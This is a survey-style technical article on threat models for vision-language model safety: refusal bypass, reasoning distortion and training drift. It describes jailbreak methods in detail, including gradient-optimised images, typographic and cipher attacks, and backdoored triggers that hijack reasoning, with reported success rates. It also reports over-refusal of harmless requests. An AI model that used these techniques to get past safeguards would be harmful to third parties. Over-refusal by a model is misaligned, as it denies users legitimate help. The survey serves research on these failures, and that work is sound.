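# Threat models for safety failures in multimodal models: refusal bypass, reasoning distortion and training drift

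## How vision-language models work and learn to refuse

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. A user gives it a photograph, a chart or a scanned page together with a question, and it writes an answer. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as help with building weapons.

The safety of vision-language models can fail in at least three ways. An image may cause a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse (refusal bypass), a manipulated image or chain of reasoning may lead it to a wrong conclusion (reasoning distortion), or later training may weaken its safety behaviour (training drift). Understanding these failures requires knowing how a model uses an image to produce an answer and how it learned to refuse requests.

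A harmless example illustrates both. Someone photographs a red street sign that bans parking from 8:00 to 18:00 and asks whether they can park there at 19:00.

### From the photograph to the answer

Most vision-language models have the three parts described in *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), a report on a fully open model. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its content. A projector converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them along with the question and writes the answer.

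Gemma 3, a family of models that anyone can download, is a convenient example. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the encoder takes square images of 896 by 896 pixels, so the software first resizes the photograph of the sign. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the next steps for the version with 4 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that are adjusted during training). The encoder cuts the square into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. Averaging over neighbouring patches leaves 256 vectors, each standing for an area of roughly 56 by 56 pixels. If the sign is far from the camera, all its lettering may fall into one or two of these areas. Resolution matters a good deal for reading text. When Google DeepMind raised the input size from 256 to 896 pixels a side in a small test model, the score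 on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, rose from 44.1 to 58.0.

The question takes a different route. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, and a lookup table supplies one vector per token. The image vectors and the word vectors then enter the language model as a single sequence. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, put the whole path into one formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

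p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

Here x is the photograph, q the question and a the answer. E is the encoder, P the projector, emb the lookup table and f the language model. The semicolon joins the two sets of vectors end to end. The model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

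The parts differ greatly in size. Lee and colleagues connected an encoder of about 417 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion parameters that had no vision, and trained only the 50-million-parameter projector between them. The finished system answered 56.8% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, an exam-style test with pictures, against 42.3% when they withheld the pictures. So a language model can make some use of images even if its own weights were never changed for that purpose. At the input, the average image vector had almost no similarity to the average text vector (a cosine similarity of 0.02, where 1 means the same direction), but by layer 77, near the end of the model's processing steps, the similarity was 0.91.

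The order of the image and the question also matters. Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* that Gemma 3 computes each image vector using the other image vectors but not a question that comes after them. The model therefore represents the sign the same way internally whether the user goes on to ask about parking or about the colour of the pole.

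The encoder is usually trained separately. Gemma 3, for example, uses SigLIP. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes that encoder's successor, whose training data came from a collection of 10 billion web images and 12 billion short descriptions. This kind of training moves an image's vector towards the vector of its own description and away from the others, with no objective for refusing requests.

A few models depart from this layout. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) examines one of them, Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate vision encoder. Findings about encoders may therefore not apply to it.

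### How training teaches refusal

A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which teaches it to continue documents, whether harmful or not. Refusal comes from later training, typically in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply requests and the responses they want, and training makes those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more probable. Google DeepMind used both stages to steer Gemma 3 away from content that its policies forbid.

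*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) summarises a more elaborate training method that OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Developers attach the text of the safety policy to a request and have a model reason about the policy before it answers. A second model filters out unsafe answers. Developers then train on the original request without the policy text, so the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

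The aim at that time was a binary decision: comply fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues consider this brittle, because it hangs on the intent that the wording of a request suggests. They show o3 answering a technical question in neutral wording and refusing a request for the same information in more suspicious wording. Or suppose the user asks how to take the parking sign off its pole. A road worker may need to know, and so may a thief. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved the judgement from the request to the answer, with a reward of the form

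r = h × s

where h measures how helpful the answer is and s how safe, each between 0 and 1. An answer that the scoring system rates as wholly unsafe earns nothing, however useful it may be. A general answer that refers the user to the road authority might earn 0.6 × 1. A model with this training will often do something between refusing and complying, which is awkward for anyone who wants to count refusals. The boundary can also shift with the user: in its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes training that makes the model's refusals adjustable, so that they cover more ground for users flagged as potentially high risk.

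A model's own refusals are a learned tendency, stored in the same weights it uses to read the sign and compare the times. Companies also put filters around their models, but the model itself has no separate mechanism for refusing. An input that shifts the model's probabilities can therefore shift its refusals, and so can any training that changes the weights.

Models can also refuse harmless requests, which Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call over-refusal in *Safe in Its Own Words*. They give the example of a photograph of a basketball game with the instruction "Shoot!!", which is about sport and deserves an ordinary response.

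Much of this training has used text alone. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) study the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations along which refused and answered requests differ. The practical reason they give for relying on text is that unsafe examples with images are much harder to collect. A vision-language model therefore typically inherits its safety from the language model inside it. The system that Lee and colleagues built is an extreme case. They never changed the weights of its text-only language model, so any refusals it had were learned from text.

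OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes an early way around the shortage. When requests were text only, GPT-4V handled those it should refuse as well as the language model it was built on. To extend refusals of illicit requests to images, OpenAI took its text-only dataset, had GPT-4 pick out the most harmful short phrases, and replaced them with pictures of the same things. Human reviewers then discarded the poor results. Because these examples began as text, they probably added little that only a picture can express. For requests involving unfounded conclusions about people in photographs, OpenAI did use examples that its own testers had gathered.

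*Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) notes that most modern vision-language models already include some safety tuning, so calling their safety training "text only" would be an overstatement. This is compatible with what D'Incà and colleagues say if the training has a visual part that is much smaller than the text part.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This is a chain of thought, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Reasoning*, describe as the decomposition of a complex problem into explicit steps. For the parking question the chain might note that the ban runs from 8:00 to 18:00, then that 19:00 is later than 18:00, and then conclude that parking is allowed. Yousaf and colleagues write the process as a product of two probabilities. With z for the reasoning and the other letters as before:

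p(z, a | x, q) = p(z | x, q) × p(a | x, q, z)

The model first produces the reasoning from the photograph and the question, and then the answer from all three. Errors can enter at either step. If the model misreads 18:00 as 19:30, it can reason correctly from that time and still tell the driver not to park. It can also read the sign and reason correctly, then give an answer that does not follow. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which models did much better at visual reasoning once they received more accurate information about the picture, so much of what looks like faulty reasoning may come from misreading the picture.

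Some models let the user turn the written chain of reasoning on or off. *One Model, Two Modes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies such models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Both modes use the same weights, but their answers can differ, so a safety test in one mode does not establish how the model behaves in the other.

### Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it for refusal training and for visual instruction tuning. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that visual instruction tuning uses pairs of images and text to train the model to follow instructions that involve pictures. Developers also choose which parts of the model to train. Lee and colleagues trained only the projector, while many others freeze the encoder and train the language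 model.

Updating every weight of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights frozen and trains small added matrices, as *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) puts it in describing its own training. The arithmetic is simple. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 represents each token with 2,560 numbers. A square weight matrix W that maps one such vector to another holds 2,560 × 2,560, or about 6.55 million, weights. LoRA replaces W with

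W' = W + BA

where B has 2,560 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 2,560 columns. The number r is the rank. At rank 8, A and B together hold 40,960 weights, which is 1/160 of the original.

The rank r limits how many independent changes the update can make to a matrix. With r = 1, the update can only shift the outgoing vector along one line, in proportion to how strongly the incoming vector matches one pattern. With r = 8, it has eight such pairs of pattern and line. Rank does not limit how large the changes are, and a typical run adapts many matrices at once.

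A small update can therefore change behaviour a great deal. Yousaf and colleagues used LoRA at rank 8 to fine-tune LLaVA-CoT, an open reasoning model, on about 4,000 examples containing safety-minded reasoning written by a stronger model. The fine-tuned model refused 71.7% of harmless but sensitive-looking requests, up from 30.7%. LoRA is mathematically no more suited to increasing caution than to reducing it.

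### Adjusting the picture instead of the weights

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to fit a fixed set of examples. An attacker can use much the same calculation to adjust an image while leaving the weights fixed. Both use the gradient, which shows how strongly a slight increase in each weight or pixel value would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output.

Pixels suit this well because they can be adjusted in small steps. A colour photograph of 896 by 896 pixels consists of about 2.4 million brightness values, and raising one of them slightly also changes the model's output probabilities slightly. An ordinary image file stores these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the steps are so fine that rounding has little effect. Text can't be adjusted this way. An attacker can compute which way to move the vector for "park", but the moved vector doesn't correspond to any word,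 and a user can only type words. The attacker therefore has to swap whole tokens and test the effect of each swap.

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the number of possible image and text inputs to MiniGPT-4, an early open model. An image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 token positions and allows about 10^362,507 combinations of pixel values, while 32 text tokens from a dictionary of 10,000 words allow 10^128. Both spaces are far too large to search by trial and error, so their size matters less than having a gradient to guide the search.

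Researchers usually limit how far the picture may move. A bounded perturbation has the form

x' = x + d, with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where x is the original image, d the change and x' the altered image. The index i runs over all the brightness values, and ε (epsilon) is the budget: no pixel changes by more than that amount in any colour channel. If ε is 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, a red value of 200 in the street sign may end up anywhere between 196 and 204. Each change is tiny, but there are 2.4 million of them and the optimisation makes them work together.

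Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, list other ways to set the budget. One limits how many values change but not the size of each change, which better describes a sticker on the sign. A small ε is meant to keep people from noticing the alteration, but the formula does not model human eyesight. It also does not cover harmful images made from scratch, because they have no original to stay close to.

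The standard way to find d is projected gradient descent, which Qi and colleagues take from work by Madry and colleagues on image classifiers. Suppose the goal is to make the model call the red sign blue. The procedure assigns a penalty that is high when "blue" is an improbable answer. It traces the penalty back through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels, then moves every brightness value a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty (the descent). It returns any value that now lies outside the budget to the nearest permitted value (the projection), then repeats these steps with the new picture. The same method can be used for other targets, such as a misread time on the sign or the opening words of an answer that the model should withhold.

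All this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, which is possible with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Jain and colleagues describe two options in that case. The attacker can send many queries and work out from the responses which changes help, or prepare the image on a model whose weights are available and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Anyone can download Gemma 3 and study it with white-box access, whereas outsiders can reach GPT-6 Astra only through OpenAI's services. Of 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 something in between and 9 a mixture. Studying a model's internal activations also requires white-box access, so outside researchers have to do that work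 on open models and learn about the strongest closed ones only indirectly.

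## What separates refusal bypass, reasoning distortion and training drift

A threat model states who or what causes a failure, what they can change, what they want and what counts as success. It also covers whether an attacker can see the model's weights. Two studies of vision-language model safety can have almost none of these parts in common.

In a refusal bypass, or jailbreak, an input gets a model to comply with a request that its safety training should make it refuse. In reasoning distortion, someone manipulates what the model perceives or how it reasons so that it reaches a wrong conclusion. Training drift is any change in safety behaviour caused by later training, intended or not.

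### The parts of a threat model

The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes each attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It leaves out failures that happen without an attacker. Training drift often has no attacker, so the table below allows for other causes. It also adds the victim and how long the failure lasts. The entries are typical values, and most have exceptions.

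| Part | Refusal bypass | Reasoning distortion | Training drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Usually the user | Usually whoever supplies the image | A developer, a data supplier or an attacker |
| Access | Queries, sometimes weights | Control of an image, sometimes of training | Training data or the training process |
| Point of entry | Image or text | Image, text or weights | Weights |
| Goal | Forbidden help | A false conclusion | Often just a new skill |
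| Victim | Third parties | The user who trusts the answer | Everyone who relies on the updated model |
| Persistence | While someone uses the input | The same, unless training planted it | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Success criterion | The model complies | The model gives a wrong answer | Safety behaviour differs before and after training |

How long a failure persists is a poor guide to where it came from. An altered image normally does nothing until someone submits it, while altered weights affect every later conversation. But a system with memory can keep an attack going without any change to its weights. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to models that combine several kinds of input, describes simulations with up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, in which one altered image in one agent's memory could set off a jailbreak that spread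 through the others.

A success criterion can have more than one condition. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) study altered images that make a model respond to the wrong scene in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They count an attack as successful only if the response serves the attacker and an outside observer still sees what the attacker wants them to see. If the goal is to deceive a user, a photograph that shows obvious tampering fails the second condition even when it fools the model.

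### What each failure changes in the model

The earlier formula for the probability of reasoning z and answer a, given image x and question q, left out the model's weights, θ. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) includes them, so the probability becomes pθ(z, a | x, q). Summing this over every chain of reasoning that could lead to an answer gives the probability of that answer.

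In an invented example, a model facing forbidden requests starts with a cautious reasoning chain 90% of the time and an eager one 10% of the time. It complies after 2% of the cautious chains and 60% of the eager ones. Overall, it complies with 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 7.8% of the requests.

A refusal bypass changes the input but not the weights θ, for example by replacing x with an altered image x′. If x′ makes the eager chain appear 70% of the time, compliance rises to 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 42.6%. Training drift replaces θ with new weights θ′, so the model's behavior changes even on the original inputs. If θ′ also makes the eager chain appear 70% of the time, the model complies with 42.6% of requests that come with ordinary images. A tester can't tell from the rate alone which of these happened, and has to restore the original input or the original weights to see which one brings the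 rate back down.

Reasoning distortion raises the probability of wrong answers, through a failure of perception or of a later step. If perception fails, the model responds to the altered image roughly as it would to a picture of something else, which we can call x*:

pθ(z, a | x′, q) ≈ pθ(z, a | x*, q)

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, also separate misunderstandings from later errors in text-only reasoning. In their example, someone sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. A model that reads "half as many" as twice as many gets 144, even though its arithmetic is correct. If the model understands the question but adds 48 and 24 to get 62, the error comes at a later step.

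### Two questions behind three names

Refusal bypass and reasoning distortion are named for what fails, while training drift is named for where the change came from, so the same failure can be an example of training drift and of one of the other two.

It is clearer to ask where the change entered and what failed. The grid below has a row for each point of entry and a column for each thing that can fail. "General conduct" covers behaviour beyond a single refusal or answer, such as hostility in reply to ordinary questions.

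| Where the change enters | Refusal | Perception | Reasoning | General conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The model recognises a forbidden request and complies | An altered image passes for another scene | False steps in the prompt lead to a wrong answer | An image makes an agent use a tool nobody asked for |
| Weights | The model refuses less after training | Mislabelled pictures teach it to misidentify things | Its steps are less sound after training | Harmful data from one field affects its answers in others |
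| Weights and input together | A planted trigger switches off refusals | A planted trigger makes it see something absent | A planted trigger redirects the chain | Harmful behaviour appears when a chosen subject comes up |

Some of the less obvious cells have published examples. Jain and colleagues describe altered images that caused a model to use tools, such as a calendar, when the user had not asked it to. They also describe a backdoor in a vision encoder, which is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Other developers may build the encoder into their own models and get the backdoor with it.

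Refusal bypass falls mainly in the top left cell of this grid. Reasoning distortion covers the perception and reasoning columns, and training drift covers the two lower rows wherever safety behaviour changes. The classes therefore overlap, most of all where a trigger was planted during training.

### Cases that cross the boundaries

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues showed that altered images can get past content filters. They perturbed ten explicit images so that models would process them as pictures of dolls or teddy bears. Three image-generating systems refused to make cartoon versions of any of the originals but accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered versions, depending on the system and the toy.

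This case is a refusal bypass if judged by its outcome. But a model should accept the same request when it comes with a picture of a real doll, and it responds to the altered image in roughly that way. Perception failed first, and the model didn't refuse because it never had to decide about explicit content. A workable rule is to classify a case by the first thing that fails and note the consequences separately.

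The order of events affects the choice of defence. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues argue that refusal training is irrelevant to these attacks because the model already responds properly to what it perceives. Their own results suggest an exception, since a broad refusal can make it pointless to fool a model without improving its perception. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify anyone in a picture, so an attempt to make them mistake a person for Elon Musk achieved nothing.

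A planted trigger that redirects reasoning is harder to classify because it depends on changes to both the training data and the input picture. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who fully controls training and the weights that other people download. The attacker mixes ordinary examples with poisoned ones, in which the picture contains the trigger and a correct chain of reasoning turns towards a wrong answer at the end. After release, the attacker can submit pictures but cannot interfere with the running model. The defender can inspect the model's output probabilities but doesn't know the trigger and has no poisoned examples.

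The original weights would not respond to the trigger in this way, and the new weights are meant to behave normally without it. The case therefore belongs in the bottom row, under reasoning, since the model may read the picture correctly and start reasoning towards the right answer before switching to a wrong one. Testing the model on clean pictures before and after training would miss the problem. Whether this also counts as training drift depends on what "safety behaviour" includes. It probably covers answers about stop signs but not answers in a school science quiz.

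When reasoning training makes refusals easier to bypass, the same model shows both training drift and refusal bypass, caused by different people. R1-Onevision is a version of the model Qwen2.5-VL with extra reasoning training. On Hades, a benchmark of image-based jailbreaks, Ghosal and colleagues report an attack success rate of 69.07% for R1-Onevision and 19.13% for its base model. Each successful attack is a refusal bypass by whoever submits the image. The increase in success rate between the two models is training drift, caused by developers who wanted to improve reasoning.

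A fuller test would measure both models on plain harmful requests as well as under the attack. The two Hades figures cover only the attack. Results on plain requests would show whether training had weakened refusals in general or only under attack.

Training drift can happen without an attacker. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a model on racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces. Their scenario is a developer whose dataset contains harmful material "inadvertently (or maliciously)". The same examples and settings produce the same kind of model whatever the developer's motive. Gulati and Raval also cite work in which training a model to forget one narrow concept caused misalignment in unrelated areas.

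### Attacks and accidents

A failure is an attack if someone causes it on purpose and an accident if nobody intended it. MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, which introduces a database of AI risks, treats intent separately from whether a human or an AI system caused the harm and whether it arose before or after deployment. The grid also keeps intent separate by leaving it out, so an attack and an accident can share a cell.

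The three definitions treat accidents inconsistently. Training drift includes them. Reasoning distortion requires manipulation, so a sticker that turns 18:00 into 19:00 on a parking sign counts, but a patch of mud with the same effect does not. A refusal bypass requires only an input that works, which a user could find by chance.

One also cannot reliably infer intent from the failure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues collected 2,429 reasoning chains from ordinary tasks and four kinds of attack. They found all six of their categories of faulty reasoning, in settings with and without an attacker. But each attack had a characteristic pattern of errors, so a large sample might point to an attack even though a single bad chain would not.

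Intent matters for estimating risk because attackers can try again. If a malicious input works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). For accidental failures, the 1% rate may be the right figure to plan around.

Sun and colleagues write that fields such as aviation and nuclear energy traditionally use "safety" for protection against unintended harm and "security" for protection against deliberate harm. They consider this division unhelpful for models themselves. A jailbreak is deliberate, but researchers usually discuss it as a safety problem, and the weakness it exploits exists whether or not anyone attacks.

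### How published taxonomies divide the field

Sun and colleagues organise threats by the flow of information that an attacker disturbs. They borrow a formula from communication theory:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

In the original theory, C is the capacity of a channel, B its bandwidth, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. Sun and colleagues use the theory to help interpret attacks. "Misleading" attacks act on inputs, either by adding noise, such as a perturbation, or by weakening the signal, for instance by putting harmful words into a picture. "Mislearning" attacks act on training. Another group of attacks extracts private information, which doesn't fit under refusal bypass, reasoning distortion or training drift.

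Misleading and mislearning correspond closely to the rows of the grid. The columns have no equivalent, so images that cause jailbreaks and images that cause false descriptions both count as misleading attacks. The formula doesn't separate them either, because it depends only on the ratio of signal to noise. For example, if S/N starts at 3, capacity is 2B, and either cutting the signal to a third or tripling the noise lowers the ratio to 1 and the capacity to B. The formula also fits jailbreaks poorly, because a model that reads harmful text in a picture and obeys it has received the message well enough. Capacity has fallen only if the correct output was a refusal.

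*Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on reasoning models by objective into four types: attacks on reasoning length, attacks on answer correctness, prompt injections (instructions disguised as ordinary input) and jailbreaks. Attacks on answer correctness fall under reasoning in the grid, but they span more than one row because they include both backdoors and errors inserted into a chain of reasoning. Some jailbreaks also work through the reasoning. In one attack the paper describes, inserted text imitated a later stage of the model's own thinking, and refusal rates fell from 98% to below 2% on models such as o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Under the first-failure rule, this attack counts as reasoning distortion because the reasoning failed before refusal did.

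Attacks on reasoning length don't fit any cell in the grid. They can make a model reason for a very long time and still answer correctly. The failure is in compute use and availability, which the three classes don't cover.

Jain and colleagues also say that they classify attacks by objective, but their four families mix the grid's two questions. Integrity, safety and control describe what an attacker wants to break, while poisoning describes how the attacker gets in. They placed one study under both safety and poisoning because it planted a backdoor to achieve a jailbreak, but the study fits in a single cell of the grid.

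The same problem appears in NIST's index of attacks on generative AI, which lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse because one technique can serve several goals. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) divides the risks another way, into compromised modality integration, modality misalignment and fused safety risks. Those headings concern how images and text combine, so a single heading can cover failures that differ on both of the grid's questions.

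### Who is harmed

In a refusal bypass, the user is often the attacker, and the harm falls on third parties. For example, a burglar who gets useful advice from the model has what he wanted, and the people he robs are harmed. Apostol Vassilev, in slides on the NIST taxonomy, defines misuse as deliberately getting around restrictions on a system, such as those meant to prevent outputs that could harm others.

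In reasoning distortion, the user is more often the victim. They may take the wrong medicine or buy the wrong watch because an altered picture caused the model to answer incorrectly. Reasoning distortion can also harm other people, for example by damaging an innocent person's reputation when the model links them to a crime.

Training drift can affect everyone who uses the updated model or builds a product on it. If the drift weakens refusals, it also exposes the third parties those refusals protected to harm.

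These differences affect who is likely to notice a failure. A user who bypasses a refusal knows it and has little reason to report it. A user who receives a distorted answer may have no reason to suspect it, because the picture looks ordinary and the explanation is plausible. The developer has a better chance of noticing drift, because it can run the same safety tests on the old and new models before release. However, a test will miss a planted trigger unless it happens to contain that trigger.

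## How images get models to answer requests they would refuse

Someone can use an image in two ways to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. They can type the request openly and attach a picture whose pixels an optimiser has adjusted to make the model more likely to comply. The picture may be unrelated to the request and look like a panda or coloured noise. Or they can type something harmless and put the harmful part in the picture, as written words, symbols or a scene in which a harmless object stands in for a dangerous one. The second method requires no access to the model's weights, but the model must be able to read the picture.

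A common explanation for both kinds of attack is that safety training on text does not generalise to images. This explanation fits attacks that use optimised pixels badly, because the harmful words often stay in the typed text, where the training should work best. Attacks that put the request in the picture are a much better test of the explanation.

### Adjusting pixels to weaken refusal

In 2023 Qi and colleagues gathered 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole, then searched for an image that would make MiniGPT-4 more likely to write them. They minimised the penalty

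L(x′) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x′)

where yᵢ is the i-th sentence and x′ the image. If a change to the pixels raises the probability of one sentence from 0.001 to 0.01, that sentence's share of the penalty falls from 6.9 to 4.6. The formula contains no user request, so the optimisation doesn't fit the image to any request in particular.

They compare the procedure to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task by optimising part of its input without changing its weights. The optimised image works rather like examples of hostile writing placed before the typed request, and the model continues in a similar style.

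Qi and colleagues then paired the image with 40 harmful requests in four groups, sampled ten answers to each request and judged them by hand. The table gives the success rate in percent.

| Input to MiniGPT-4 | Attacks on groups of people | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Altered image, ε = 16 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
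| Altered image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimised text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

Compliance also rose for requests about disinformation and violent crime, which the 66 sentences did not cover. But MiniGPT-4 did not refuse very reliably to begin with. Even with an ordinary picture, it complied with requests about violence and crime half the time. A version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which had much more safety training, is a better test of what an image can overcome. On text openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations, its share of toxic outputs rose from 9.2% to 52.3%.

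Optimising the text took about 12 times as much computation as optimising the image, and the text did worse than the unlimited image in every group. Qi and colleagues caution that a better way of searching over words might narrow the difference.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, targeted compliance more directly. They paired harmful requests with opening words that agree to help, then optimised an image to make the model more likely to produce those openings. Their target was also a LLaVA model built on Llama 2 Chat. Given an ordinary photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the model complied with 4% of 100 requests that had not been used in the optimisation. With altered images, compliance jumped from 8% at ε = 2 to 76% at ε = 4, and was 92% at both ε = 8 and ε = 16.

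Removing the limit altogether lowered the rate to 64%. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the optimisation then fitted the opening words too closely, so that the model agreed to help but didn't go on to do so. Agreement in the first sentence is only a proxy for harmful help, and a test that checked for nothing else would have counted these responses as successful attacks.

The same study also tried reasoning distortion, using a related procedure to make the model treat the Eiffel Tower as if it stood in Rome. This was harder, and at ε = 16 the altered picture produced answers consistent with the false location on only 10% of the test questions.

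Both methods need gradients through the whole model. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, needed only the vision encoder, in their case CLIP, which anyone can download. They chose a harmful picture x* as a target and adjusted an innocent-looking picture x′ until its vector, E(x′), was as close as possible to the target's, E(x*). The typed request was vague and took its subject from the picture.

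This attack worked in 85% to 87% of attempts on LLaVA and 60% to 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, another open model, depending on the kind of target picture. When the target was the vector of a written phrase instead of a picture, it worked less than 1% of the time. Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to the distance between image vectors and text vectors, which Lee and colleagues later measured.

In this attack, a harmful meaning that arrives through the image gets past the model's refusal. The optimisation mainly hides the harmful picture from people and filters. By the first-failure rule, the attack looks like a failure of perception, since the model responds to a picture that isn't there. But that mistake can't explain why the model complied, because it makes the request look worse to the model.

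Random noise can disrupt attacks that depend on a delicate pattern of pixels. Qi and colleagues added noise to their altered images and then had an image-generating model restore them. For the image whose pixels they had changed without limit, the share of toxic continuations from MiniGPT-4 fell from 66.0% to between 31% and 34%, about the same as with an ordinary image. Attacks that use readable images don't share this weakness, since a sentence in large black letters would still be legible after the same treatment.

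### Putting the request in the picture

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) reworded forbidden questions, rendered each as an image of text, and added a neutral typed instruction to continue from what the image showed. They tested 500 questions on ten topics with six open models, made five attempts at each, and counted a question as answered if any attempt succeeded. On average, the models answered 82.5% of the requests shown as images, compared with 44.8% of the plain typed questions. Random noise did not stop the attack.

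The averages combine very different results. The rate for a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Vicuna 13B, a language model with weak refusals, rose only from 83.4% to 85.2%, because it already answered most of the typed questions. The rate for the version built on Llama 2 Chat rose from 23.8% to 82.6%. Its increase was larger on the seven of ten topics where it had been strict, from 5.1% to 76.9%. On the other three, which concerned expert advice, it had already answered two thirds of the typed questions.

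CogVLM had the largest increase, from 8.2% for typed questions to 87.0% for pictures, but its result is the least informative. The low starting figure mostly reflects the model's difficulty with questions that come without a picture, rather than safety. When Gong and colleagues typed a question about malicious web scripts, it replied that the image did not mention a method. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% for typed questions and 81.6% for pictures, and the difference falls from 37.7 to 29.5 percentage points.

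A control on 50 of the questions better isolates the effect of the picture. Gong and colleagues typed out the full text of the attack, including the words in the image. LLaVA answered 60% of the typed versions and 92% of the pictured ones, MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 Chat answered 30% and 90%, and CogVLM answered 0% and 82%. Since the words were the same, the image clearly made a difference.

The attack needed both the picture and wording that drew the model into continuing, however. When the image showed the original question and the typed text just asked for an answer, the three models answered 0%, 26% and 4% of the questions. LLaVA had answered 32% of those questions when they were typed, so this kind of picture worked less well on it than plain text.

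Gong and colleagues concluded that training had matched images to text in meaning but not in safety. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *PolyJailbreak* that visual inputs face weaker safety constraints than text. They suggest this is probably because safety training data with harmful images is scarce and pictures are more ambiguous than text.

Researchers often use two other attacks, both from 2024, for comparison. MM-SafetyBench replaces the key phrase in a request with a picture of it, an image of the written phrase, or both. Hades uses specially made images to hide and strengthen the harmful intent.

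*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI security company Enkrypt AI, tested typographic images on newer models. Plain-text requests rarely succeeded. The method of Gong and colleagues reached a 75% success rate on Llama 4 models for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, but only 9.1% for a general set of harmful requests. Every visual method stayed below 25% on GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V, even for the more specialised questions. The size of any gap between text and image attacks on these models depends greatly on the subject and the developer.

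### Four disguises with matching text

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test of the claim because it pairs each visual attack with a text counterpart. It uses 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and six models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

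In the visual cipher, one picture spells out the request in symbols and another gives the key. The text version replaces the words with invented ones and types out the key. Object replacement swaps a dangerous object in a realistic scene for something like a banana, and the surroundings suggest what belongs there. Text replacement does the same to a word on a book cover or film poster. Both share one text version, a set of sentences in which a harmless word replaces the harmful one. In the riddles, the model has to complete an analogy to find a missing concept, using clues given as either drawings or words.

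In every case the typed prompt told the model to work out the hidden meaning before carrying out the task. Without that instruction, models often just described the pictures.

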